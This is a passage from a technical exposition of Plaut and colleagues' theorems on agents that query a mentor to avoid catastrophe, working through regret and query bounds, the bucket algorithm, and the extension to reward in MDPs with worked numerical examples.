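In these formulas, the regret equals the square of the fraction of steps on which the agent queries the mentor. For n = 1, the agent asks on 10% of its steps and has a regret of 0.01. For n = 10, it asks on 72% of its steps and still has a regret of about 0.52.

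The missing factors make the bottom row worse. With log T restored, the regret bound for n = 10 rises until T reaches about 1.3 billion and falls below 1 only after about 4 × 10^41 steps. The query bound for n = 10 also becomes useless at a million steps if each of the ten numbers ranges from 0 to 1. Two such inputs can be up to 3.16 apart, and 3.16^10 is about 100,000, which puts the bound far above one query per step. The agent may do much better than these bounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

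The value of ε in Theorem 5.2 is one of many that work. For n = 1, ignoring logarithms, any power of T strictly between T^(−1/2) and T^(−1) gives subconstant regret and sublinear queries. Over a million steps, with the other factors again set to 1, ε = T^(−0.6) gives a regret of about 0.06 with 63,000 queries, and ε = T^(−0.9) gives a regret of about 0.00002 with 501,000. A designer who cares more about safety than about the mentor's time could therefore choose a smaller ε than the one in the theorem. In their JMLR paper, Plaut and colleagues build the algorithm from separate modules and obtain different rates.

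### Unknown horizons and more than two actions

The agent needs to know the policy class and the horizon T, but not L or σ. Plaut and colleagues add that the standard doubling trick removes the need to know T. The agent runs the algorithm for a fixed number of steps, restarts it with twice the horizon, and repeats.

The share of steps with a query still goes to zero under this scheme, but the bound on total regret doesn't, because the regrets of successive phases add up. If the first phase lasts a million steps and n = 1, the simplified formula gives a regret of 0.01 for that phase, about 0.008 for the second, and so on, for a total of about 0.05 over an unlimited number of phases. This guarantee is still useful because the total stays bounded forever. A designer can lower the total by starting with a longer phase, but later phases can't cancel the regret from the first.

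For simplicity, Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 cover only two actions. To handle more, the agent runs one copy of the algorithm per action, and each copy learns to predict whether the mentor would take that action. If no copy calls for a query and at least one predicts that the mentor would take its action, the agent takes one of the predicted actions. Otherwise it queries the mentor. The bounds on regret and on the number of queries both grow in proportion to the number of actions.

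### One run and many kinds of harm

Because the agent does not observe the payoffs, its behaviour with a given mentor satisfies the bounds for every payoff function that obeys local generalization.

Suppose three inspectors judge the same run of the boiler using different payoff functions, which cover the risks of an explosion, a toxic leak and permanent damage to the turbine. One learner and one set of queries are enough for all three. Each inspector can get an upper limit on the additive regret by multiplying the number of mistakes the agent made in the run by ε^(1/n) and by their own value of L. The limit would hold even if an inspector chose the payoff function after the run, with full knowledge of the agent's mistakes.

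However, the mentor must be a good guide to all three risks. If the mentor vents at 0.5 to prevent an explosion, but venting above 0.4 releases toxic gas, the payoffs for leaks jump where the mentor switches actions. Local generalization then fails for the second inspector, so the theorem gives no guarantee about leaks.

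## Which mentors can be learned from

The algorithm that asks about unfamiliar inputs can safely imitate only some mentors. Plaut and colleagues prove its bounds for mentors whose policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or with finite VC dimension if the inputs are σ-smooth.

### What the conditions exclude

A finite list of policies has finite Littlestone dimension. A complete tree of depth d has 2^d paths, and each path needs a different policy, so a list of 1,000 policies has a dimension of at most 9.

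The Littlestone condition excludes some infinite classes of very ordinary mentors. The standard example is the class of mentors who follow a threshold, taking action 0 when a reading between 0 and 1 is below some cut-off and action 1 otherwise. In ordinary online learning, the adversary starts with the reading 1/2, declares the learner's action wrong, and moves to the midpoint of the half where the cut-off could still be. It can repeat this forever, so the learner is wrong on every step. Any class that contains the thresholds, such as the policies that take action 1 inside a single interval, has the same problem.

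This attack needs unlimited precision. A 16-bit digital sensor has only 65,536 possible readings, so there are 65,537 distinct thresholds, and their Littlestone dimension is 16. A mentor who follows a threshold on such a sensor therefore satisfies the condition.

Finite VC dimension allows thresholds and intervals at any precision, but σ-smoothness restricts the inputs. If the baseline is uniform, no single input can have positive probability, which excludes a machine that starts every day in exactly the same state. A uniform baseline also excludes two sensors that always agree, because their readings lie on a diagonal line with zero area. The JMLR paper allows any fixed baseline, which could assign positive probability to the repeated state or the diagonal, but the agent would need to know that baseline to build a suitable cover.

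In the JMLR paper, a small σ also increases the regret bound less. The first paper's bound contains the factor (d/σ) log T, where d is the VC dimension. The JMLR paper replaces this factor with d log T + 1/σ, using a sharper result for the case where one policy in the class is always correct. With d = 2, σ = 0.01, a million steps and hidden constants set to 1, the factor falls from about 2,763 to 128. However, the later bound shrinks more slowly as T grows. With n = 1 and L = 1, the full regret bound for the same million steps is about 28 in the first paper and 4 in the later one, so neither would guarantee anything useful.

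### Why the agent needs to know the class

The agent builds its cover from the policy class, and the bound on mistakes relies on some policy in the cover being always or nearly always right. In learning theory, realizability is the assumption that the class contains a perfectly accurate policy. Here it means only that the class contains the mentor's policy, so a reckless mentor can satisfy it as easily as a careful one.

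A class that almost contains the mentor's policy is not good enough. Suppose its best policy disagrees with the mentor on 1% of steps. In the earlier example with a million steps and n = 1, this allows about 10,000 additional mistakes. The distance rule still limits the loss from each mistake to 0.0001 × L, but with L = 1 these losses could add as much as 1 to the regret. If each mistake carried a 0.0001 risk of catastrophe, an otherwise perfect agent would have a 37% chance of surviving all 10,000. A longer run makes this worse, because the additional term in the bound grows like the cube root of T.

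A designer can make the class larger to be more confident that it contains the mentor's policy, but this weakens the bounds. For example, policies that take action 1 on up to m separate intervals have VC dimension d = 2m, so allowing ten intervals instead of one makes d ten times as large. The class of all policies contains every possible mentor, including the coin-flip mentors that no agent making sublinearly many queries can imitate safely.

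The mentor also has to be consistent. Each policy assigns one action to each input, so no policy class contains a mentor who runs the boiler at a pressure of 0.48 on Monday and vents it at 0.48 on Tuesday. Including the day in the input would allow such a mentor, but would add a dimension to the space the agent has to cover.

### One learner per action

Plaut and colleagues handle more than two actions by running one copy of the algorithm per action, a standard method called one-versus-rest. Each copy's policy class consists of the policies in the original class, each converted to a yes-or-no output for whether it takes that copy's action.

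Suppose the boiler's mentor runs it below one pressure threshold, vents it above a higher one, and throttles it in between. The rules for running and venting are each thresholds, which have VC dimension 1. The rule for throttling is an interval, which has VC dimension 2. All three dimensions are finite, so the method works.

The mentor takes exactly one action, so exactly one of the correct answers is yes. If every copy is right, the agent takes the mentor's action. The agent therefore makes a mistake only when at least one copy is wrong, so its total mistakes are at most the sum of the copies' mistakes.

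The loss from each mistake is no larger than before. A copy outputs yes without querying the mentor only if the mentor took that action on a nearby stored query, so local generalization still limits the loss to L times the distance threshold.

The query bounds for the copies add up, though. For a million steps and n = 1, with all other factors set to 1, the bound is 100,000 queries per copy. With ten actions, the total bound would be a million queries, or one per step.

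The agent can do better than this, because one answer from the mentor shows whether each copy was right. The copies could even share the same coin flips for their random queries, since the proof for each copy only requires each flip to be independent of the past. Plaut and colleagues expect that versions of the two dimensions designed for many actions would also improve the bounds, but note that these generally do not handle σ-smooth inputs.

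### Why thresholds become learnable

The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with a mentor can learn thresholds even if an adversary chooses every input with unlimited precision.

This is possible because local generalization keeps the loss from a mistake small near the mentor's cut-off. Suppose the agent takes the wrong action at x. The mentor takes that same action on the other side of the cut-off, at inputs arbitrarily close to the cut-off. The loss at x is therefore at most L times the distance from x to the cut-off.

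Now consider the adversary who keeps halving the interval. Its first input is at most 1/2 from the cut-off, its second at most 1/4, and so on. If the agent asks on the first 20 steps and is wrong on every later one, its total loss is at most

L × (1/2²¹ + 1/2²² + …) = L/2²⁰,

which is less than one in a million when L = 1. An ordinary learner counts all these mistakes equally, so its regret is linear.

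The adversary can do real harm only by presenting many inputs that are some distance from the cut-off. An agent can counter this by asking the mentor again in any region it uses heavily.

### The bucket algorithm

In an appendix to the January 2025 version of their first paper, Plaut and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this for inputs consisting of a single number. It divides the inputs into intervals called buckets. The designer chooses a number g, which sets the initial length of a bucket at 1/g and the number of uses before a split at T/g. On each step, the agent does the following:

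1. It finds the bucket that contains the input, or creates one of length 1/g if there is none.
2. If the bucket contains no earlier query, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores it.
3. If the bucket contains a query and has had fewer than T/g uses, the agent repeats the stored action without asking.
4. If the bucket has already had T/g uses, the agent splits it in half, sets the count of uses for both halves to zero, and returns to step 2 with the half that contains the input.

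For example, let T = 100 and g = 10, so buckets start with length 0.1 and split after ten uses. These numbers are too small for a useful guarantee, but they show how the algorithm works. The mentor runs the boiler below 0.47 and vents at 0.47 or above.

| Steps | Pressure | Bucket | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.4 to 0.5 | The agent asks, and the mentor runs |
| 2–10 | 0.48 | 0.4 to 0.5 | The agent runs without asking, though the mentor would vent |
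| 11 | 0.48 | 0.45 to 0.5, after a split | The agent asks, and the mentor vents |
| 12–20 | 0.46 | 0.45 to 0.5 | The agent vents without asking, though the mentor would run |
| 21 | 0.46 | 0.45 to 0.475, after another split | The agent asks, and the mentor runs |

The adversary causes the agent to make nine mistakes before each split. The bucket's length limits the loss from each mistake to 0.1 × L in the first round and 0.05 × L in the second, and the limit halves again in each later round.

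Without splits, the adversary could put every input in the bucket that contains the cut-off. In a run of a million steps with L = 1 and 31,623 buckets, the agent could lose almost 1/31,623 on nearly every step. Its total loss could approach 31.6, which would make catastrophe practically certain.

### Deriving the bounds

A segment is an interval on which the mentor always takes the same action, and K is the smallest number of segments that covers all inputs. A threshold policy has K = 2.

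The agent can make a mistake only if the input and the query in its bucket lie in different segments, so the bucket must contain a boundary between segments. For a single boundary, the losses add up as follows:

- The initial bucket has length 1/g, so each mistake loses at most L/g. The agent uses the bucket at most T/g times before splitting it, for a total loss of at most LT/g².
- After the split, only one half still contains the boundary. It is half as long and allows the same number of uses, so its total loss is at most LT/(2g²).
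- Each further split halves the limit again.

The sum is at most LT/g² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2LT/g². There are K − 1 boundaries, and Plaut and colleagues round this up to K, which gives

regret ≤ 2LKT/g².

This limits the additive regret, and therefore also the difference between the mentor's and the agent's chances of survival.

For the queries, we only need to count buckets, because the agent asks at most once in each. If the inputs span a distance D (the diameter), at most Dg + 2 initial buckets are needed to cover them, including one that sticks out at each end. Each split uses up T/g steps, so there are at most g splits, which create at most 2g new buckets. The total is (D + 2)g + 2, and so

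queries ≤ (D + 4)g.

Setting g = T^c for any c between 1/2 and 1 makes both the regret and the share of steps with a query go to zero. The next table uses c = 3/4, K = 2, L = 1 and inputs between 0 and 1.

| Steps, T | g | Regret, at most | Queries, at most | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 31,623 | 0.004 | 158,000 | 16% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 5,000,000 | 5% |

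With a million steps, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore at most 0.4 percentage points below the mentor's. The limit is actually half that, a regret of 0.002, because a threshold has only one boundary. The limit on queries also falls, to about 63,000, because one of the halves still contains the old query after a split, so the agent needs at most one new query per split.

These bounds have no hidden constants, and they hold on every run rather than on average, because the algorithm is deterministic. The agent needs to know only T, not L, K or a policy class. The proof also works for any number of actions, so the agent doesn't need a separate copy of the algorithm for each one.

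The bucket algorithm also needs fewer queries than the Hedge-based one. For n = 1, if we ignore all factors except powers of T, the Hedge-based algorithm needs 100,000 queries to achieve a regret of 0.01 over a million steps, while the bucket algorithm needs 10,000.

However, the argument depends on each input being a single number, so that a boundary is a point and lies in only one bucket at a time. With two numbers per input, the boundary is usually a curve. If we divide a square into g smaller squares, a curve crosses about √g of them. With T/g uses per square and a loss of about L/√g per mistake, the bound on the total loss is about LT/g even before any splits. This bound goes to infinity whenever g is sublinear in T, so the same proof does not give subconstant regret.

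### The case that remains open

Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an agent can learn every policy class of finite VC dimension when an adversary chooses the exact inputs. The bucket algorithm resolves this question only for mentors with few segments. The class of policies with two actions and at most K segments has VC dimension at most K, because alternating between the actions on K + 1 readings requires K + 1 segments. But a low VC dimension does not limit the number of segments, because a class with only one policy has VC dimension 0 even if that policy has a million segments.

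One simple case that remains open is a mentor who divides a plane with a straight line and takes a different action on each side. The class of such mentors has VC dimension 3 and infinite Littlestone dimension, and each input is two numbers, so neither algorithm's guarantee covers it against an unrestricted adversary.

The gap disappears if inputs have limited precision, though the resulting bounds can be poor. Ten 16-bit readings have 2^160 possible combinations. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, a standard counting result, shows that a class of VC dimension d has at most (eN/d)^d distinct policies on N inputs. The Littlestone dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of that number. For policies that divide the ten-dimensional input space with a flat boundary, d is 11, so the Littlestone dimension is at most about 1,740. The existing theorem therefore applies, but the regret bound grows in proportion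 to this limit, which is about 160 times the VC dimension.

The question still appears to be open. The 2026 JMLR paper keeps the same two conditions in its final theorems, and later work on related problems does not answer it.

*Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser et al., 2025) proves regret bounds that depend on the VC dimension and the complexity of the input space, by comparing the learner with a relaxed benchmark. Some of these bounds also depend on a margin, but only logarithmically. This seems promising for the mentor problem, where errors near the mentor's boundary do little harm. But an adversary could place most inputs close to that boundary, where the mentor's own policy would fail a test that requires a margin. A bound relative to such a benchmark would then give little information about the agent's mistakes elsewhere.

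Two papers from February 2026 study learners that may abstain from predicting. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, an adversary inserts inputs into a stream of independent random draws. For policies that divide a plane with a straight line, the paper proves a combined error of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* covers every class of finite VC dimension d, with an error of order d²T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, but only if the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. Both results use the random inputs, whereas in the open mentor problem the adversary may choose every input. Even in the abstention model, it is not known whether finite VC dimension is enough when the adversary can react to the learner.

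## From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The bounds so far concern only safety, and an agent can be as safe as its mentor while earning much less reward. In their JMLR paper, Plaut and colleagues answer the question their first paper left open by proving that an agent can also have sublinear regret on reward, with sublinear queries and no resets. The proof assumes that the mentor's policy class is learnable, as before, and that local generalization also holds for the transitions between states.

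The result covers multichain MDPs, including those with infinitely many states, and the mentored agent doesn't need to know the transition graph, which records where each action can lead. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) also covers multichain MDPs, but its methods require finitely many states and a known transition graph.

### Two runs from the same start

In an MDP, the adversary chooses only the transition function P, the mentor's policy πᵐ and the distribution of the first state. After that, each new state is a random draw from P(s, a), where s is the current state and a is the agent's action. At each step, the agent earns a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1.

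For reward, Plaut and colleagues let the mentor make a separate run from the same starting distribution, so that regret includes the cost of ending up in bad states. If sₜ is the agent's state on step t and sₜᵐ is the mentor's, the MDP regret is the expected value of

Σ r(sₜᵐ, πᵐ(sₜᵐ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ).

An agent in Hell whose mentor went to Heaven has a regret of T − 1 by this measure.

Suppose a rover collects samples on a plateau for a reward of 1 per step. Beside the plateau is a canyon that the rover can't climb out of, where it can earn only 0.2 per step. The mentor never falls in. In a run of 1,000 steps, the rover makes one mistake, on step 100, that gives it a 1% chance of sliding into the canyon. If it slides, it loses 0.8 on each of the remaining 900 steps, so its expected MDP regret is 0.01 × 900 × 0.8, or 7.2. If the payoff is instead the chance of staying out of the canyon, the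 same mistake adds only 0.01 to the safety regret.

In general, a small permanent risk can reduce reward by up to T times as much as it reduces safety. A bound on safety regret therefore gives sublinear reward regret only if the safety regret goes to zero.

The agent never observes rewards, although learners in MDPs ordinarily do. Plaut and colleagues leave out these observations because their algorithm doesn't need them, which makes the theorem stronger. But without them, the agent can't find out whether another policy would earn more than its mentor's.

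### Learning from a sample of the mentor's answers

The JMLR proof consists of three reductions. It starts with a full-feedback learner, an ordinary online learner that finds out the correct action after every step. Here the correct action is the mentor's, so full feedback would require querying the mentor on every step.

On each step, the agent instead queries independently with probability k/T, so it makes k queries on average. It updates the learner only on the steps with a query and uses the learner's current prediction on the others.

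Theorem 1 bounds the cost of this. If the full-feedback learner has regret of at most R(T) over T steps, where R is a concave function, then the sampled version has regret of at most

(T/k) × R(k).

The learner sees about k steps and has regret of at most R(k) on them. It predicts before the coin flip that determines whether it sees the step, so on average it does no worse on the steps it doesn't see. Its expected regret over all T steps is therefore at most (T/k)R(k). The actual number of queries varies around k, but because R is concave, this variation can't raise the bound.

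The proof also has to show that the sampled steps form a valid learning problem. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the original adversary is σ-smooth, so is the one the learner faces. This needs proof because an adversary who adapts to the agent's behaviour could in principle look more concentrated once the learner skips some steps. They credit the basic idea to a 2005 paper by Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, who proved a similar result for one algorithm.

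Because the policy class contains the mentor's policy, the learner's regret equals its number of mistakes. If the class has Littlestone dimension d, Littlestone's algorithm makes at most d mistakes, so the sampled version makes at most dT/k on average. If the class instead has VC dimension d and the states are σ-smooth, the bound is of order (T/k)(d log k + 1/σ).

With a million steps, k = 31,623 and d = 1, the new bound allows about 32 mistakes. The first paper's bound for its version of Hedge allows about 29,600 with the same number of random queries. It grows like (T/k)², compared with T/k for the new bound.

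### Making any learner safe

The second reduction adds the familiarity test from the first paper, so the agent follows the learner only when there is a stored query nearby with the same action, and otherwise asks the mentor. The distance threshold is ε in the JMLR paper and ε^(1/n) in the first paper.

Theorem 5 applies this test to any learner that chooses its action without using the current step's answer. If the learner makes at most k queries on average, then

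additive safety regret ≤ L × ε × (expected mistakes),

and the number of queries is at most of order

k + (expected mistakes) + |A| × E[Dⁿ]/εⁿ,

where |A| is the number of actions and D is the largest distance between two states in the run. The last term comes from the packing argument. The logarithmic form of safety regret has the same bound divided by the lowest possible payoff, μ₀.

Combining the test with an arbitrary learner is difficult because the learner's guarantee assumes that the agent takes the actions the learner proposes. In unfamiliar states, the agent takes the mentor's action instead, which can change the states that follow. The agent therefore keeps a simulated history for the learner, which lists the proposed actions as if the agent had taken them all.

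The proof then defines a second adversary who sees only this simulated history. This adversary can work out what the agent actually did on every step from the proposed actions and the mentor's policy, so it can present the same states as the real adversary. The learner's guarantee holds against every adversary, including this one, so it also holds in the real run.

In the million-step example, suppose each state is a single number between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.001. The safety regret is at most 0.001 × 32 × L, or about 0.03 × L. With two actions, the agent makes at most about 2,000 queries on unfamiliar states where the learner proposed the right action. Adding the random queries and the wrong proposals brings the total to about 33,700 queries, or 3.4% of steps.

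### Bad states and bad actions

The last reduction does not change the algorithm. By Theorem 8, if an algorithm's additive safety regret is at most R for all payoffs that satisfy local generalization, then its MDP regret is at most (T + 1) × R.

To prove this, Plaut and colleagues introduce the reward that the mentor would earn by acting in the agent's states. Adding and subtracting this amount splits the MDP regret into two parts:

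- State-based regret is the mentor's reward in its own states minus the reward it would earn in the agent's states. It measures how much worse the agent's situation has become.
- Action-based regret is the reward the mentor would earn in the agent's states minus the agent's actual reward. It measures how much worse the agent acts in the situation it is in.

The rover's slide adds 7.2 to the state-based regret and nothing to the action-based regret. If the wrong move on step 100 had earned 0.5 instead of 1, the action-based regret would be 0.5.

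Plaut and colleagues believe this decomposition is new. Researchers usually split regret using value functions, which give the total reward an agent can expect from each state onwards. In this decomposition, every term is the reward of a single step, and long-term effects appear only through the states the agent reaches.

### Payoffs that stand for transition probabilities

Most of the proof concerns state-based regret. Let Δₜ be the largest amount, over all sets of states X, by which the mentor's chance of being in X on step t exceeds the agent's. If the only difference between the two runs is that the agent has a 3% chance of being in the canyon, then Δₜ = 0.03. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the state-based regret on step t is at most Δₜ. If each Δₜ is at most R, the state-based regret over all T steps is at most T × R.

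The agent and the mentor start from the same distribution, so Δ₁ = 0. If the agent always took the mentor's action, any existing difference between the two distributions could not grow. The difference therefore grows on step i only to the extent that the agent's action leads to different places, and by no more than the largest value, over all sets X, of

E[P(sᵢ, πᵐ(sᵢ), X) − P(sᵢ, aᵢ, X)],

where P(s, a, X) is the probability that action a leads from s into X.

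This expression has the same form as a difference in payoffs. The appendix of the JMLR paper picks any set Xᵢ for each step before t and defines the payoff as

μᵢ(s, a) = P(s, a, Xᵢ).

The payoff on step i is now the probability of landing in Xᵢ, and the expression above is the mentor's expected payoff minus the agent's. The proof sets every payoff to 1 from step t on, so those steps add nothing. The sum of the differences equals the additive safety regret for these payoffs, which is at most R by assumption. This bound holds for every choice of the sets, including the worst one on each step, so Δₜ is at most R.

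The agent knows nothing about the sets Xᵢ and doesn't need to, because its safety guarantee covers all admissible payoffs at once. The proof also requires that payoffs can change from step to step, because each step needs its own set. In the first paper, Plaut and colleagues described such changes as "not a core part" of the problem and allowed them only because that paper's proof still worked.

For the rover, Xᵢ could be everything outside the canyon or the set of places with good samples. A rover that never leaves its base stays out of the canyon but does badly when Xᵢ is the set of places with good samples, so avoiding one danger is not enough for high reward. An algorithm must nearly match its mentor for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, and such an algorithm will also nearly match the mentor in where it goes.

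The reduction uses additive regret, not the logarithmic form, because an action that cannot lead into Xᵢ has a payoff of 0.

The action-based regret is easier to bound. Theorem 8 assumes that rewards satisfy local generalization too, so the proof can treat the reward as one more payoff function and bound this part by R. Theorem 9 drops the assumption and counts mistakes instead, since a mistake costs at most 1 in immediate reward. Its bound is

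MDP regret ≤ (expected mistakes) + T × (safety regret).

In the example, the first term is about 32 and the second is about 31,600 × L. Dropping the assumption therefore barely weakens the result, and it lets rewards jump at the points where the mentor changes action.

The factor T in front of the safety regret is unavoidable. If an agent goes to Hell with probability c on its first step, while its mentor goes to Heaven, the agent's MDP regret is c(T − 1).

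### The final rates

Theorem 10 combines the three reductions, with

k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)).

If we ignore everything except powers of T, the exponents follow in a few lines:

- Mistakes: T/k = T^(1/(2n+2)).
- Safety regret: ε × T/k = T^(−2/(2n+2)) × T^(1/(2n+2)) = T^(−1/(2n+2)).
- Regret on reward: T × T^(−1/(2n+2)) = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).
- Queries on unfamiliar states: 1/εⁿ = T^(2n/(2n+2)).
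- Random queries: k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The random queries outnumber those on unfamiliar states, so the total number of queries grows at the same rate as the regret on reward. With the other factors restored, the regret is at most of order

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ),

and the number of queries is at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ]).

When the Littlestone dimension is finite and states are unrestricted, the 1/σ terms disappear. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state MDPs where every error is recoverable. Earlier regret guarantees for mentored agents in multichain MDPs covered only finitely many states.

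The next table compares the two papers' algorithms over a million steps. Its third algorithm is the JMLR one with different values of k and ε. As in the earlier table of rates, every factor except the powers of T is set to 1.

| Algorithm | Numbers per state, n | Safety regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| JMLR paper | 1 | 0.03 | 31,600 |
| JMLR paper, other settings | 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
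| First paper | 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| JMLR paper | 10 | 0.53 | 534,000 |
| JMLR paper, other settings | 10 | 0.52 | 518,000 |

The JMLR algorithm queries the mentor less often than its predecessor but has a slightly worse safety bound. Theorem 8 applies to both, because the first paper also bounds additive regret. The safety regret in the table is therefore also the most reward the agent can lose per step on average. For n = 1, that is 0.01 or 0.03 out of a possible 1. For n = 10, it is more than half of the possible reward, before counting the factor log T.

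The other settings are ε = T^(−2/(2n+1)) and k = T^(2n/(2n+1)). They do not appear in the JMLR paper, but Theorems 5 and 9 hold for any k up to T and any positive ε, so the proof covers them. With these settings, the number of random queries, the number of queries on unfamiliar states and the regret on reward all grow at the same rate, T^(2n/(2n+1)), which is slower than the rate in Theorem 10. The distance threshold is the same as in the first paper. The improvement comes from the random queries, which can be much rarer because the new bound on mistakes is better.

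The improvement is smaller once we count constants. For two actions, states between 0 and 1, L = 1 and a class of Littlestone dimension 1, the published settings give at most about 33,700 queries and a regret on reward of about 31,700. The other settings give about 30,100 queries and a regret of 10,100.

Plaut and colleagues also say that the usual regret bounds for full-feedback learners, roughly √T, are too weak for this chain of reductions. This is true for n ≥ 2, but for n = 1 a bound of √T would be enough, since k = T^0.9 and ε = T^(−0.6) give about T^0.95 regret on reward and T^0.9 queries. In higher dimensions, the argument depends on the much smaller number of mistakes possible when one policy in the class is always right.

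### When actions lead to different places

For reward, Plaut and colleagues assume that local generalization holds for transitions:

‖P(s, πᵐ(s)) − P(s, πᵐ(s'))‖ ≤ L‖s − s'‖.

The left-hand side is the total variation distance between two distributions of the next state, one for the mentor's action in s and one for the action borrowed from s'. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of states. The proof needs this distance because its payoffs are the probabilities of landing in arbitrary sets of states.

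The condition is much more demanding than the version for payoffs. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) points out that total variation may be too strict on continuous spaces, because the distance between two certain outcomes is 1 unless they are identical, however close they are. The JMLR paper does not work out what this means for its own assumption, but the consequences are severe when transitions are deterministic.

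In the earlier car example, the mentor brakes 50 metres from an obstacle, although continuing becomes dangerous only at 30. This mentor satisfies local generalization for payoffs with L = 0.05. Suppose that, from any distance, braking moves the car 5 metres closer and continuing moves it 10 metres closer. At 50 metres, the two actions lead to 45 and 40 metres, so the total variation distance between them is 1. The mentor continues at 50.001 metres, a millimetre away, so L would have to be at least 1,000 per metre. Points closer to 50 metres require even larger values, so no finite L is enough. The mentor's safety margin doesn't help, because total variation distance counts every difference in destination, even harmless ones.

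If transitions are deterministic and different actions always lead to different states, the mentor can take different actions only in states at least 1/L apart. If the states form a continuous line, steps shorter than 1/L connect any two states, so the mentor must take the same action everywhere.

The condition can still hold if there are gaps between states. On a grid of squares one unit apart, it holds with L = 1 for every mentor. But then the problem is so easy that most of the algorithm is unnecessary. Once the threshold ε is below 1/L, the mentor takes the same action in any two states within ε of each other. An agent could copy the nearest stored answer within that distance and ask when there is none. It would never make a mistake or need to know the policy class. With the threshold in Theorem 10, ε is below 1/L for every run longer than L^(n+1) steps.

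Random noise weakens the condition. Suppose that braking leads to a uniformly random position between 40 and 50 metres and continuing leads to one between 35 and 45. Half of each range overlaps the other, so the total variation distance is 0.5, and the gap between states with different mentor actions must be at least 0.5/L instead of 1/L. A gap is still necessary unless both actions have exactly the same distribution of next states at the point where the mentor switches.

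*Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021) describes a case where noise would help more. If the next state is a continuous function of the state and action plus noise with a continuous density, the transition probabilities change continuously in total variation. Turning a steering wheel by 10 or 10.1 degrees would then lead to nearly the same distribution of positions. A mentor whose steering changed smoothly and gradually enough with the state could satisfy the condition without any gaps. The JMLR model, however, has a finite list of actions, so the mentor's action can change only in jumps.

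The condition is most natural where actions have little effect on what comes next, except for the risk of catastrophe. Suppose an agent reads X-rays from a queue of unrelated patients. The next patient is the same whatever the agent decides, unless an error causes a scandal that closes the clinic for good. The total variation distance between two decisions is then the difference in their risk of closure, and the condition becomes the same as local generalization for payoffs. The theorem fits this kind of work reasonably well, but it fits navigation poorly because almost every action changes where the agent will be next.

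One alternative is Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. The distance between arriving at 45 metres and at 40 metres would then be 5 metres, and the mentor's change of action would require a smaller gap if the two destinations were closer together. However, the existing proof would not carry over directly, because a cliff edge could lie between two nearby destinations. A small Wasserstein distance would therefore not guarantee a small difference in the risk of falling.

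The σ-smooth version of Theorem 10 is restrictive in another way, because it requires the transitions to be σ-smooth. If a transition leads to a state with certainty, that state must have a probability of at least σ under the baseline distribution, and at most 1/σ states can. If all transitions are deterministic, the agent can therefore reach at most 1/σ states. Even if other transitions are random, a Hell consisting of a single inescapable state needs a baseline that gives this state positive probability. The version for finite Littlestone dimension does not require smooth transitions.

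### When nobody knows how long the run will last

The algorithm needs the horizon T to set both k and ε. For each of the first two reductions, Plaut and colleagues note that standard doubling tricks can remove this requirement by restarting the algorithm with longer and longer horizons.

This is fine for the first reduction, where the goal is ordinary sublinear regret. For the second, it conflicts with the paper's statement that choosing the settings as a function of T is "the key to subconstant regret". The paper does not address this conflict. The argument below goes beyond the paper and shows that no doubling scheme can achieve subconstant regret in general.

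An agent that doesn't use T behaves the same on step 10 whether the run lasts 100 steps or a million. If the mentor is optimal, the agent can never make up for an earlier loss in payoff, so any expected regret by step 10 remains in the total at every later horizon. The total can go to zero only if the agent never has any expected regret, which means that it can never risk an action worse than the mentor's.

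In some environments, this forces the agent to ask on every step. Suppose the states are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the mentor takes action 0 in every state except possibly one, where it takes action 1. This policy class has Littlestone dimension 1, and the states all lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that knows T can achieve subconstant regret with sublinear queries. The adversary shows the states in order, once each. The mentor is perfectly safe, and the wrong action in any state carries a risk equal to the distance to the nearest other state. This satisfies local generalization with L = 1. In state 1/10, for example, the nearest other state is 1/11, so the risk is 1/110.

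Suppose the agent has found no special state by step 10 and decides with probability q not to ask. It cannot tell from what it has seen whether 1/10 is special. Whichever action it prefers is wrong in one of the two environments, so its expected regret from this step is at least q/220 in at least one of them. A longer run does not reduce this regret.

To achieve subconstant regret in both environments, the agent must therefore ask on step 10 with certainty. The same argument applies to every other step, so if the mentor has no special state, the agent makes T queries in T steps. In this example, no algorithm that works without knowing T, including one that uses doubling, can combine subconstant regret with sublinear queries.

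An agent that knows T avoids this problem by taking smaller risks on longer runs. If an agent uses doubling and its first phase lasts a million steps, the regrets of the phases add up to about 0.2 over an unlimited run. This figure assumes the JMLR rates for n = 1, with all other factors set to 1.

The consequences are worse for reward because the third reduction multiplies the safety regret by about T. If the safety regret stays at 0.2, the bound on MDP regret is about 0.2 × T, which is linear in T.

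The same example shows that this loss is real and not just a weakness of the bound. Suppose the right action always leads to the next state in the list with a reward of 1, while the wrong action may lead to Hell, with the same probability as before, where the reward is 0 forever. This MDP satisfies local generalization for transitions with L = 1. If the agent skips the query on step 10 with probability q, in one of the two environments it ends up in Hell with probability at least q/220, and its expected regret is at least (q/220)(T − 10). With q = 1, this regret is about 0.45% of the mentor's total reward, and the percentage does not shrink as the run gets longer.

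Doubling works in ordinary online learning because the regrets of separate phases add up. With MDP regret, they would add up only if the agent and the mentor began every phase in the same state, which amounts to a reset. Without resets, the agent may begin a phase in Hell, because it starts wherever the previous phase left it.

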